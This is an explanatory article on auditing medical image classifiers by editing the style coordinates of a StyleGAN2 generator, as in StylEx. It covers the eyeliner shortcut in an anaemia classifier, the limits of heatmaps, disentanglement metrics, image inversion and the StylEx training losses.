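# Finding what an image classifier relies on by editing the latent coordinates of a GAN

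## Why edit images to explain a classifier

An image classifier is a trained model that gives an image a score or probability for each class, such as "healthy" and "diseased". A set of labelled test images is enough to measure how often it is right. Finding out which image features its answers depend on is harder, because the model's weights were learned from examples and nobody wrote those features down. One way to find them is to have a second model redraw a photograph with one visual property altered. A researcher then runs the classifier on both versions, and the difference in output is the effect of the edit.

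In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) edited photographs of the front of the eye to explain a classifier that estimates from such photographs whether a patient's haemoglobin is below 11 grams per decilitre, a sign of moderate anaemia. One edit, which made eyeliner thicker and denser, raised both the predicted probability of low haemoglobin and the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the experts who reviewed the edited photographs suspected that make-up was a proxy for sex and age.

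This example illustrates most of the subject's terms. Eyeliner thickness is an *attribute*, a visual property that an editor can change. The redrawn photograph is a *counterfactual image*, an image edited to show what change would alter the classifier's output. Sex is a *confounder*, a variable linked both to the label (low haemoglobin) and to something visible in the image (eyeliner). Eyeliner is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not for the reason the user wants. A classifier that relies on eyeliner would probably do worse in a clinic where few women wear make-up.

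Before a classifier gives a probability, it computes a raw score for each class, called the *logit*. With two classes and a single logit *z*, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Increasing *z* from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 50% to 73%, but increasing it from 4 to 5 moves it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Researchers often measure edits in logits because an edit that changes the logit equally in two images can change the probability a lot in one and very little in the other.

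Classifiers have learned other shortcuts besides eyeliner. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews earlier work in which medical classifiers exploited the type of scanner, text markers on the film, chest drains and surgical skin markings. Such shortcuts inflate accuracy on test images that resemble the training images, so a good test score does not rule them out. Accuracy drops only when the classifier is used where the association does not hold.

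### What a heatmap leaves open

The common tool for inspecting such a classifier is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output. *CE-FAM* (2025) sorts the methods by how they compute that contribution. Some use gradients, which measure how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these rates along a path between the image and a blank or neutral baseline. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps of the network's last convolutional layer, coarse grids that record where each learned pattern occurs, and weights each grid by the gradient of the score. RISE hides random parts of the image, records the score each time, and averages the masks, weighted by those scores.

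All of these produce one number per location, which cannot show whether the classifier used the colour, texture or edges there, or the size or shape of an object. Suppose a heatmap for the haemoglobin classifier highlighted the upper eyelid. The classifier could be responding to eyeliner, pale skin at the lid margin, sparse lashes or a drooping lid. *TextCAM* (2025) similarly notes that heatmaps mark important positions without explaining which visual pattern the model extracts there. Even the object can be ambiguous. One heatmap in *Salient ImageNet* (2021) covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Heatmaps are even worse at showing attributes with no particular location, such as the overall size or colour of something, as *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out. That paper introduced StylEx, the editing method that Lang and colleagues used.

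Babenko, Mitani and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting hidden signs of diabetes in external eye photographs*, trained a model to detect diabetic disease of the retina from pictures of the front of the eye, where the retina is not visible. Their heatmaps highlighted the pupil and parts of the iris and the white of the eye. Diabetes is known to affect pupil size, so they guessed that the model was measuring it, but the heatmaps could not show whether it was. To test the guess, they trained a separate detector to measure each pupil as a fraction of the iris, then added that measurement to a simple statistical model based on age, sex and similar facts. The measurement generally improved the simple model by about one percentage point or less, though it added three to four points for two conditions in one of the three test sets. The photograph-based model still did better in every case. Pupil size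 was therefore not all, or even most, of what that model relied on, and the heatmaps did not show what else it might be using.

The other study dealt with low haemoglobin itself. In *Discovering novel systemic biomarkers in photos of the external eye*, Babenko, Traynis and colleagues (2022) trained new models on photographs with regions blacked out or the colour removed. Removing colour worsened the haemoglobin predictions more than most others, but a model trained on greyscale images and one trained on only the iris both still beat the simple statistical model. The researchers inferred that the system was detecting "other novel signals for anemia" besides the colour of the conjunctiva, the membrane over the white of the eye.

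The eyeliner result seems to weaken part of that inference. Dark eyeliner is still visible in greyscale, so make-up could explain the greyscale result. It can't explain the iris-only result, because a picture of the iris contains no eyelid, so something else must also carry information. Retraining also changes the question, because a new model trained on irises shows what information irises contain, which may differ from what the original model used when it had the whole eye. Babenko, Traynis and colleagues were clear that their experiments revealed only the location of the signal.

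People also read more into heatmaps than they contain. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts a well-known check from 2018, in which researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels. The network could do no better than guess, yet many heatmap methods produced sensible-looking outlines of the digit, much like those for a properly trained network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at heatmaps and judged whether a network depended more on the picture or on a caption written into it. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), heatmaps gave a small but real benefit. The study asked 64 participants to predict whether a network would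 recognise a cat or a horse in a new image, and those with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without.

The study closest to the eyeliner problem is *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022). They trained models on images to which they had deliberately added shortcuts. In one task they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of one age group, and in other versions they added stripes or blurred the background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to clean images and counted how often the prediction changed to the linked class. They classed a model as reliant on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every class and every shortcut.

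Heatmaps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when the model did not. For dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely plain gradient maps matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. The maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal model. Every heatmap method they tried performed poorly on background blur, which has no crisp outline to highlight.

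They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants not warned about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the faulty model, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Those who were warned rejected it only when they saw explanations from a method that scores concepts the user names in advance. With heatmaps, they gave it a median rating of 3.

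Heatmaps can help confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but nobody suspects eyeliner. Adebayo and colleagues did not test edited images, so their experiment does not show whether editing would have done better.

### Which changes count as an explanation

A heatmap marks a place in an image without showing what change there would affect the classifier's output. A counterfactual explanation describes such a change. *Explaining in Style* defines it as a statement that if the input had been x̃ instead of x, the output would have been ỹ instead of y, and requires that the difference between x and x̃ be easy to explain. For a classifier of cats and dogs, an example might be that larger pupils would lower the probability of "cat" by ten percentage points. The requirement that the difference be easy to explain matters most, and two simple ways of producing x̃ fail it.

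One way to look for what makes a classifier label an image "cat" is to compare the image with any dog photograph. The classifier's output differs, but so do the ears, muzzle, fur, pose and background, so the comparison doesn't isolate the feature that mattered. Methods that morph a cat smoothly into a dog have a milder form of this problem, because all the relevant attributes change together.

The opposite approach is to look for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Given a classifier *f* and an image *x* of predicted class *y*, the search is for the image x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ is some other class. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, observe that this formula defines both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example, which is an input changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a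 network confidently wrong. Applied to a loan decision, the search gives something like "with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 you would have got the loan". Applied to pixels, it usually gives faint, patterned noise that does change the output but is useless to a doctor as an explanation.

The same procedure explains a loan decision but not the classification of a photograph. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, suggested that this is because adversarial research uses the wrong measure of distance, which spreads tiny changes over many pixels, and because the resulting images lie outside the space of real ones. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Changing a single pixel is often enough to cause an error, and such a sparse change still explains nothing. Adversarial images also still fool classifiers after someone prints and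 photographs them, so they can exist in the real world. Browne and Swift argue instead that the procedure fails on photographs because the brightness of a pixel, unlike income, means nothing to people.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, instead distinguishes the two by their relation to the true label and by how far each may be from the original. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual image may be classified correctly for what it now depicts. This formal distinction is useful, but Browne and Swift's point matters more for someone trying to find an unknown shortcut. The search needs to vary quantities whose changes people can recognise, rather than pixels.

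### Editing through a generator

An image generator supplies other quantities to search over. The generator here is part of a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The *generator* turns a list of numbers, the *latent code*, into an image. The *discriminator* learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, only the generator is needed to make images, and changing the latent code changes the image in ways that usually keep it similar to the training images.

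What makes this useful for explanation is that in some generators, notably StyleGAN2, certain internal numbers each control something a person can name, such as the width of a pupil. (These are not the latent code itself but values computed from it further inside the network.) The researcher does not need to have thought of pupils, or eyeliner, beforehand. The method has five steps:

1. Train a generator on the same kind of images that the classifier handles. Ordinary GAN training takes no account of the classifier and may leave out the fine details it depends on, so StylEx brings the classifier into the training.
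2. Search the generator's internal coordinates. Raise and lower each one, redraw the images, run the classifier on them, and keep the coordinates that move its output most.
3. Look at the edits, usually as pairs of images or as short animations that flick between the two.
4. Name what changed. This step is human judgement, and in medicine it takes specialists. Lang and colleagues report that their experts sometimes could see a change and not describe it.
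5. Check the name. If a coordinate thickens the eyeliner and also darkens the lashes, the classifier's response belongs to the pair, and "eyeliner" is only a guess about which part counts.

The first two steps are computation, and the rest depend on people. A heatmap needs none of these steps and works on a single image without a generator, whereas training a StyleGAN takes a lot of data and computing.

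### The classifier and the label

Everything the method finds is a fact about the classifier. *Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022) says that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". When thicker eyeliner raises the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, the experiment shows only that this model responds to this edit. Checking whether patients who wear eyeliner have lower haemoglobin requires the patients' records, and neither the records nor the edits alone can establish whether there is any biological connection.

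It is easy to confuse a change in the classifier's prediction with a change in the condition it predicts. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a blog post also called *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, write that thicker eyeliner "correlated with lower hemoglobin levels", although the edits measured the classifier's predictions. The caption under the pictures has the correct wording, "lower predicted hemoglobin". The mistake does little harm here because readers are unlikely to conclude that make-up causes anaemia. But if the attribute sounded medical, such as a paler eyelid, the same mistake would present a quirk of one model as a finding about disease.

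Someone who wants to know about the disease can leave the classifier out. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) also edit images with StyleGAN2, but they start from two sets of images, such as healthy people and patients. They separate what the sets share from what is particular to each, and swap only the particular part. They consider it an advantage that the images are less sensitive to a classifier's biases, including its use of shortcuts. This is a drawback for an audit, because the auditor is looking for those biases. Leaving out the classifier also does not remove confounders from the data. If the patients in one set wear more eyeliner, eyeliner is part of what distinguishes the sets.

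## The style coordinates of a generator

StylEx edits scaling factors inside a StyleGAN2 generator. Karras, Laine and Aila introduced the original StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). Karras, Laine and colleagues revised it into StyleGAN2 in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), partly because the original's images had blobs that looked like water droplets.

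### From noise to an image

The generator makes an image in three steps:

1. It draws 512 random numbers from a normal distribution. This list is the latent code *z* (not to be confused with a logit).
2. A *mapping network* of eight layers turns *z* into another list of 512 numbers, *w*.
3. A *synthesis network* builds the image. It starts from a 4×4 grid of learned values, the same for every image, and doubles the resolution repeatedly, up to 1024×1024 pixels in the largest version. *w* enters at every layer. Random noise maps, also added along the way, settle details such as where individual hairs fall.

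Each convolution layer in the synthesis network takes in a stack of grids, or *channels*, and combines them into a new stack. Each channel records where some learned pattern occurs. The layer first computes one *style value* per channel from *w*, using a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant):

s = Aw + b

The style value s_i multiplies everything in channel i. StyleGAN2 gets the same effect by multiplying the layer's weights instead. If v_ijk is the weight that links input channel i to output channel j at position k of the filter, then:

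v′_ijk = s_i · v_ijk

v″_ijk = v′_ijk / √(Σ_i,k (v′_ijk)² + ε)

The second formula keeps the strength of each output channel roughly constant, and the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Only the relative sizes of the style values in a layer matter, so doubling all of them changes almost nothing. Suppose an output channel draws on two input channels with weights 3 and 4. With both style values at 1, the final weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Raising the first style value to 2 makes them 0.83 and 0.55, so the edit strengthens the first channel and weakens the second. With hundreds of input channels, raising one style value usually weakens each of the other channels only slightly.

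*StyleSpace* is the space of all these style values, and each value is one style coordinate. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman counted 9,088 of them in a 1024×1024 generator (*StyleSpace Analysis*, 2020). Of these, 6,048 scale the channels of the main convolution layers, and 3,040 belong to the small layers that convert channels into red, green and blue. The early layers have 512 coordinates each, and the last ones have 32.

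In normal use, the 512 numbers in *w* determine all 9,088 style coordinates. Changing one coordinate alone therefore usually gives a combination that the mapping network would never produce. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the resulting image will look real, but experiments have found that it often does.

### Coarse and fine layers

Karras, Laine and Aila showed what different layers control by mixing two generated faces. They took most of the style values from face A and copied those of certain layers from face B. Copying the values for the layers at 4×4 and 8×8 pixels transferred B's pose, face shape, general hairstyle and glasses. The values for the 16×16 and 32×32 layers transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. Those for the layers at 64×64 and above transferred mainly the colour scheme and fine texture.

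The individual coordinates that Wu and colleagues identified fit this pattern. They found coordinates for glasses in the 8×8 layers, smiling at 16×16, black and blond hair at 64×64, and lipstick at 128×128. The coordinates in the colour-conversion layers changed only colour, and only over broad areas.

### Disentanglement

Style coordinates are easiest to interpret if each changes only one attribute. A space with this property is *disentangled*. In an *entangled* space, one coordinate changes several attributes together, for example by greying the hair and adding wrinkles.

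Karras and colleagues argue that some entanglement in *z* is unavoidable because *z* has a fixed distribution and every draw has to give a plausible image. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. If one coordinate of *z* controlled hair length and another controlled sex, some draws would produce a long-haired man, which the discriminator would penalise. Training therefore warps the relation between *z* and the image until that combination disappears, and the attributes no longer line up with separate coordinates. The distribution of *w* is not fixed, so the mapping network can undo much of the warping.

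Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores. They train a model to predict each of K attributes from the coordinates, and record how important each coordinate is to each prediction. If P_ij is the share of coordinate i's importance that goes to attribute j, its *disentanglement* is:

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

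A coordinate's *disentanglement* score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one attribute and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With four attributes, a coordinate that matters equally for two of them and not for the others scores 0.5. The overall score averages the coordinates' scores, giving more weight to the more important coordinates. *Completeness* applies the same idea to each attribute, and is 1 if a single coordinate accounts for it. *Informativeness* measures how well the coordinates predict the attributes.

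Eastwood and Williams designed the scores for synthetic images, such as computer-drawn teapots, whose true attributes are known. To apply them to a generator trained on real faces, Wu and colleagues used 40 classifiers to label attributes such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick. They generated 500,000 images and dropped attributes that were nearly always present or absent. For each remaining attribute, they kept only the images with classifier scores in the top or bottom 2%. They separately tested *W+*, an extended space with a different *w* for each of the 18 layers.

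| Test | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 attributes | *z* | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 31 attributes | *w* | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 31 attributes | StyleSpace | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 25 attributes | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 25 attributes | StyleSpace | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The two tests used different images, so their scores are comparable only within each test. StyleSpace did best in both, but *w* was almost as informative, so *w* holds nearly the same information in a more mixed form. Wu and colleagues attribute the mixing to the fact that one number in *w* affects whole layers, whereas a style coordinate scales one channel.

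*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes the formula for giving a low score to a coordinate that captures one attribute well and all the others equally poorly, although such a coordinate is a good one. A bigger problem for someone auditing a classifier is that the scores cover only measured attributes. A coordinate that changes lipstick and eyeliner together would appear to change only lipstick if nobody had measured eyeliner.

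The classifiers used for measuring were also entangled. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man, and their grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman. They judged the change in a logit to be a better guide than its value, and used these changes to measure an edit's side effects. They edited each image until the target attribute's logit had moved by a set amount, then divided the change in every other attribute's logit by that logit's normal spread and averaged the results. For sex, grey hair and lipstick, editing a single style coordinate had smaller side effects than using two earlier methods, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, which change many style values at once. The logits also moved slightly when Wu and colleagues changed only the random noise maps, so a very small response to an edit may not be meaningful.

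### Finding the coordinates for a known label

Wu and colleagues find which of the 9,088 coordinates controls grey hair by comparing example images that show grey hair with the generator's whole output. This step is needed because a high disentanglement score does not identify the coordinate for a given attribute. The method does not require a second group of images without the attribute, which for blond hair would have to include every other hair colour.

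For each example, they subtract the coordinate's mean μ over all generated images and divide by its standard deviation σ:

δ = (s − μ) / σ

They then rank the coordinates by θ, the absolute value of the mean of δ over the examples, divided by the standard deviation of δ over the same examples. A high θ means that the examples differ from the average image in a consistent way. Here is an invented case with three grey-haired portraits:

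| | Coordinate A | Coordinate B |
|---|---|---|
| μ and σ over all generated images | 2.0 and 0.4 | 1.0 and 0.5 |
| Values in the three portraits | 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 |
| δ | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 0.0, 2.0, 4.0 |
| Mean of δ | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation of δ | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| θ | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Coordinate A ranks higher than coordinate B because it shifts in all three portraits. Coordinate B is further from its usual value on average, but in one portrait it doesn't shift.

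Wu and colleagues tried this on 26 facial attributes, with 1,000 examples of each, and checked the top 30 coordinates for each attribute by eye. They found at least one controlling coordinate for 16 attributes, and for 14 of those the top-ranked coordinate was a controlling one. In a test on sideburns, smiling and grey hair, only 20 examples were enough to put a controlling coordinate in the top five more than 92% of the time, provided the search covered only coordinates that act on the relevant part of the face.

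The ten failures mostly involved attributes that correlate with others in the training photographs, such as high cheekbones with smiling. "Young" had no coordinate of its own, though wrinkles, glasses and grey hair did. The search also missed the separate coordinates for arched and bushy eyebrows. Wu and colleagues found these with another method, which compares the pixels each coordinate affects with a map of the face's regions. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that an attribute has no coordinate.

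People can also look for coordinates without labels. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) describes changing coordinates one at a time in a generator of monkey faces and finding some that opened the mouth or changed the size or direction of the eyes. This is slow because there are thousands of coordinates.

### Why labels do not reveal what a classifier uses

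The label-based search needs an attribute that someone has already thought of. Nobody auditing the haemoglobin classifier would have collected examples of eyeliner.

An auditor could instead label images with the classifier's own predictions, taking as examples those with a high predicted probability of low haemoglobin. *Explaining in Style* used the search similarly as a baseline, and editing the coordinates it found changed far fewer predictions than editing StylEx's. One likely reason is that θ measures association. If most of the example images show women, a coordinate for eyebrow shape may rank high whether or not the classifier responds to eyebrows. To test whether it does, the auditor has to edit the eyebrows and run the classifier again, but the search doesn't include this step.

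Human judgement about relevance can also hide a shortcut. Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed (2023), in *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging*, trained StyleGAN2 on 200,000 pictures of the gut from swallowable cameras. They extracted 512 candidate directions in the space of *w*, and a gastroenterologist helped them pick those that showed disease, such as ulcers and polyps. They left out others as irrelevant to the diagnosis, including one for the type of camera. That is reasonable for explaining a diagnosis in medical terms, but a classifier might well use the type of camera as a shortcut. Vats and colleagues also acknowledge that their explanations can use only concepts the generator has learned.

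### Giving a photograph a latent code

Before editing a patient's photograph, a researcher has to find a latent code from which the generator produces nearly the same picture. This step, called *inversion*, is unnecessary for generated images, whose codes are already known.

One way to find a *w* that reproduces a photograph is optimisation. Karras and colleagues start from the average *w*, generate an image, compare it with the photograph using LPIPS (a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's features), and adjust *w* to reduce the difference. They repeat this 1,000 times, adjusting the noise maps as well. The method reproduced StyleGAN2's own images almost perfectly, but its versions of real photographs differed clearly from the originals, even when the photographs were in the training set.

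Optimising more numbers gives a closer match. When Wu and colleagues inverted photographs into *w*, W+ and StyleSpace, the match was worst for *w* and best for StyleSpace. The ranking was reversed for the quality of later edits, and editing the StyleSpace codes produced obvious flaws. *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal and colleagues, 2019) used W+ to reproduce pictures of cars with a generator trained on faces. A good match therefore does not show that the coordinates will have their usual effects on that image.

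The alternative is an *encoder*, a network trained to predict the code from the image in one pass. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) compared an encoder that was free to choose a different *w* for each layer with one trained to keep each layer's *w* similar to the others and to those the mapping network produces. The constrained encoder reproduced faces less accurately, with an average LPIPS difference of 0.23 against 0.17. But when 87 people compared edited faces, they picked the constrained encoder's as more realistic 86% of the time. In one photograph of a horse, the free encoder preserved the saddle but gave the horse an unrealistic head.

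Wu and colleagues compromised by running an encoder and then 50 steps of optimisation. Later methods have improved on these results, but *The Devil is in the Details* (2024) still called it an open problem to invert an image quickly and get a result that is both accurate and easy to edit.

A realistic reconstruction can still mislead an audit. Tov and colleagues give the example of a system that reproduces every face perfectly except that it adds a realistic beard to every man. Each picture would look natural, yet a classifier might score it quite differently from the original. An auditor should therefore run the classifier on both the photograph and its unedited reconstruction. If the scores differ, the reconstruction has already changed something the classifier uses. The auditor should then measure the effect of an edit against the reconstruction, because a comparison with the photograph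 would include both changes. Even then, if the reconstruction has lost eyeliner that was in the photograph, edits to the reconstruction may not show how the classifier treated that eyeliner.

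## Training the generator together with the classifier

If a generator never learned to draw eyeliner, no inversion method can make it reproduce the eyeliner in a photograph. StylEx addresses this during training by giving the generator the classifier's output for each photograph and penalising the generator when the classifier scores the redrawn image differently from the original.

### What ordinary training leaves out

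In ordinary GAN training, the discriminator checks images one at a time. A picture of a healthy retina can pass as real, so a generator that draws only healthy retinas largely meets the training objective. Suppose 10% of the real photographs show disease, and the generator draws healthy retinas perfectly but no diseased ones. Given equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible discriminator would put the probability that a healthy image is real at 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 47%. If the generator also drew diseased retinas in the right proportion, the probability would be 50%, so the generator receives only a small penalty for leaving out the disease.

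*Explaining in Style* reports this failure with a classifier for diabetic macular oedema, a condition in which leaking blood vessels make the centre of the retina swell. When the generator was trained without information from the classifier, its images all fell into the "healthy" class, so they couldn't show what the classifier treats as a sign of disease. When the classifier was involved in training, the generator drew hard exudates, which Lang and Mosseri describe as a well-known marker of the condition. Editing ten coordinates then changed the predicted class of every retinal image tested, compared with none when the generator was trained without the classifier.

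Training with the classifier also made a large difference for diseased leaves, but almost none for faces. *Explaining in Style* attributes this to the size of the features. Leaf and retinal disease show up as small, local details that a GAN can easily miss, whereas a generator of faces has to draw hair and glasses anyway. The comparison removed the classifier's output and the classifier loss together, so it can't show which mattered more.

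### How StylEx redraws an image

StylEx uses four networks: the classifier C, an encoder E, the generator G and the discriminator D. C is already trained and its weights stay frozen, so, as Lang and Cole-Lewis note, an existing classifier can be used unchanged. If its weights could change, training might reduce the classifier loss by making C give every image the same score, and C would no longer be the model that the auditor wanted to explain.

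For each real image x, training goes through these steps:

1. Run C on x and record the output, C(x).
2. Run E on x to get w, a list of 512 numbers. The encoder takes the place of StyleGAN2's mapping network.
3. Append C(x) to w. With two classes there are two logits, so the list grows to 514 numbers.
4. Use the affine map in each layer to turn this longer list into style values.
5. Have G draw a new image, x′, from the style values.
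6. Run D, C and E on x′, compute the losses, and adjust E and G to reduce them. D has its own update, which makes it better at telling real images from redrawn ones.

Some of these details come from van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*. They rebuilt the system using the one trained model that the StylEx team had published and correspondence with Lang. They report that the encoder has the same structure as StyleGAN2's discriminator.

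Appending C(x) changes the formula for the style values to:

s = A₁w + A₂C(x) + b

Each style coordinate can now depend directly on the classifier's logits. If a coordinate has a weight of 0.3 for the "diseased" logit, raising that logit from 1 to 3 raises the coordinate by 0.6, whatever w contains. *Explaining in Style* argues that this helps StyleSpace capture more of the attributes that affect the classifier. StylEx keeps C(x) at its true value and edits the style coordinates one at a time. Changing C(x) by hand and redrawing the image, which is roughly how generators that take a target score work, would change many coordinates together.

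The encoder trains alongside the generator, so every photograph gets a code without a separate inversion step. All the layers share the same w, which probably suits editing, given Tov and colleagues' results with their constrained encoder.

### The losses

The 2021 version of StylEx minimises a sum of four losses, one of which has three parts:

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_rec = L_pixel + L_LPIPS + L_w

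| Loss | Formula | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L_adv | ln(1 + e^(−D(x′))) | Images that look fake |
| Path regularisation, L_reg | (‖Jᵀy‖₂ − a)² | Large jumps in the image after small changes in w |
| Pixel, L_pixel | ‖x′ − x‖₁ | Wrong colours and positions |
| LPIPS, L_LPIPS | LPIPS(x′, x) | Blur and missing texture |
| Latent reconstruction, L_w | ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁ | Information in w that does not show in the image |
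| Classifier, L_cls | D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)] | A redrawn image that the classifier scores differently |

In the adversarial loss, D(x′) is the discriminator's raw score, which is high for images that look real. The generator's loss falls from 2.13 at a score of −2 to 0.69 at 0 and 0.13 at 2. The discriminator minimises ln(1 + e^(D(x′))) + ln(1 + e^(−D(x))), which pushes its scores down for redrawn images and up for real ones.

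Path regularisation comes from StyleGAN2. J is a table of how fast each pixel changes with each number in w, y is an image of random noise, and a is the running average of ‖Jᵀy‖₂. The loss is small when a step of a given size in w changes the image by about the same amount, whatever the starting point and direction. Without this loss, the image might barely change over most of a coordinate's range and then change abruptly, making edits of a fixed size hard to compare.

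The three reconstruction losses compensate for one another's weaknesses. The pixel loss adds up the absolute differences between the original and redrawn images. If w does not specify exactly where a hair lies, a blur over all the likely positions gives the lowest pixel loss. LPIPS penalises the blur because it does not compare the images pixel by pixel. The latent loss, which *Explaining in Style* adapted from an earlier GAN, StarGAN v2, runs the encoder again on the redrawn image. If w records a pair of glasses and the generator leaves them out, the second code will differ from the first.

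A redrawn image can score well on all of these measures and still lose details the classifier uses. Suppose a retinal photograph measures 256×256 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the generator omits a deposit of 5×5 pixels, so that each of those pixels is off by 0.5. The average error over the whole image is about 0.0002. Brightening the entire image by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, produces an average error about fifty times as large. LPIPS is more sensitive to structure, but it does not depend on this particular classifier's features.

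The classifier loss supplies that connection. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Suppose the classifier gives the original photograph a 90% probability of disease and the redrawn one 60%. With the redrawn image's probabilities as p and the original's as q, the loss is:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31

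The 2023 medical paper by Lang and colleagues writes the two sets of probabilities in the opposite order, which gives different values:

| Probability of disease in the redrawn image (original: 90%) | Loss, 2021 order | Loss, medical paper's order |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 2.16 | 3.20 |

In either order, the loss is close to zero for a small discrepancy and large when a diseased retina is redrawn as healthy. As the redrawn image's probability of disease approaches zero, the 2021 loss for this photograph levels off at 2.30, while the medical paper's loss keeps growing. The medical paper's order therefore penalizes this error more heavily, though the two papers may differ only in notation.

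None of these losses uses the true label. If the classifier wrongly gives a healthy patient a 90% probability of disease, the generator has to produce an image to which the classifier gives the same wrong probability. This is what an auditor wants, because the classifier's mistakes also need explaining. Photographs without a diagnosis can also help train the generator, since the losses don't need labels.

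### The same score for a different reason

The classifier loss compares the classifier's outputs for the original and generated images, and many different images produce the same output. Lang and Mosseri's claim that this loss "guarantees" that the generated image will include the subtle details that matter to the classifier is therefore too strong. A generator could draw a deposit in the wrong part of the retina, or draw some other sign of disease, and still have a classifier loss of zero. Appending C(x) makes such substitutions easier, because the generator receives the classifier's score even when w has lost the detail that produced it.

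The generator might also learn to set the classifier's score with an adversarial pattern too faint for people to see. Training adjusts the generator using information about how each pixel affects the classifier's output, which an attacker also uses to build an adversarial example. The other losses would do little to prevent this, since a faint pattern barely changes the pixels. Lang and colleagues say that their loss also encourages the classifier's internal activations to match, which would make such a pattern harder to learn, but the formula they give includes only the final outputs.

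The visible attributes found with StylEx, such as hard exudates, suggest that the classifier doesn't rely on invisible patterns alone. A substituted detail is a more serious problem when explaining a single patient's result, because it would give the wrong explanation. Lang and colleagues advise against that use, saying that the method may not consistently show why a model gave a particular output for a particular image.

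*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) objects more broadly that any separately trained generator adds confounding effects of its own. Its method does not use one. It identifies in advance which pixels were responsible for the classifier's positive answers, finds examples in images similar to the one under study, and copies some of those pixel values into that image. The result depends only on the classifier and real images, but a copied patch does not isolate an attribute such as colour or size. *Explaining in Style* criticised an earlier patch-swapping method for this and for producing images that were often unrealistic.

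### The medical version

For eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, Lang and colleagues trained StylEx at a higher resolution. They give the objective as:

min over E and G, max over D: L_adv + 0.1 L_rec + 0.1 L_cls

Here L_rec contains only the pixel and LPIPS losses, and the formula omits the latent reconstruction loss and path regularisation. For most tasks, C also predicted sex and age, which allowed a later check for confounders.

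The settings for the 2021 version in this table are those that van de Geijn and colleagues report:

| | 2021 version | Medical version |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 256×256 | 512×512 |
| Training steps | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Weight of the classifier loss | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weight of the reconstruction loss | 1 overall (pixel 1, LPIPS 0.1, latent 0.1) | 0.1 |
| Hardware and time | 8 GPUs, about a week | 4 TPUv3 chips, 8 days |

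The smaller weights in the medical version do not necessarily mean that the classifier had less influence. A weight's effect depends on the sizes of the losses being combined, and the size of a pixel loss depends on whether the program sums or averages the pixel differences.

The classifiers in the medical study were new versions of published ones. The original external-eye system averaged several models and took images of 587×587 pixels. Lang and colleagues replaced it with a single model that took 512×512 images, the size their generator produced. The eyeliner finding therefore applies only to this simplified classifier. The experiment did not test the original system, though it probably relied on similar features because it learned from the same kind of photographs.

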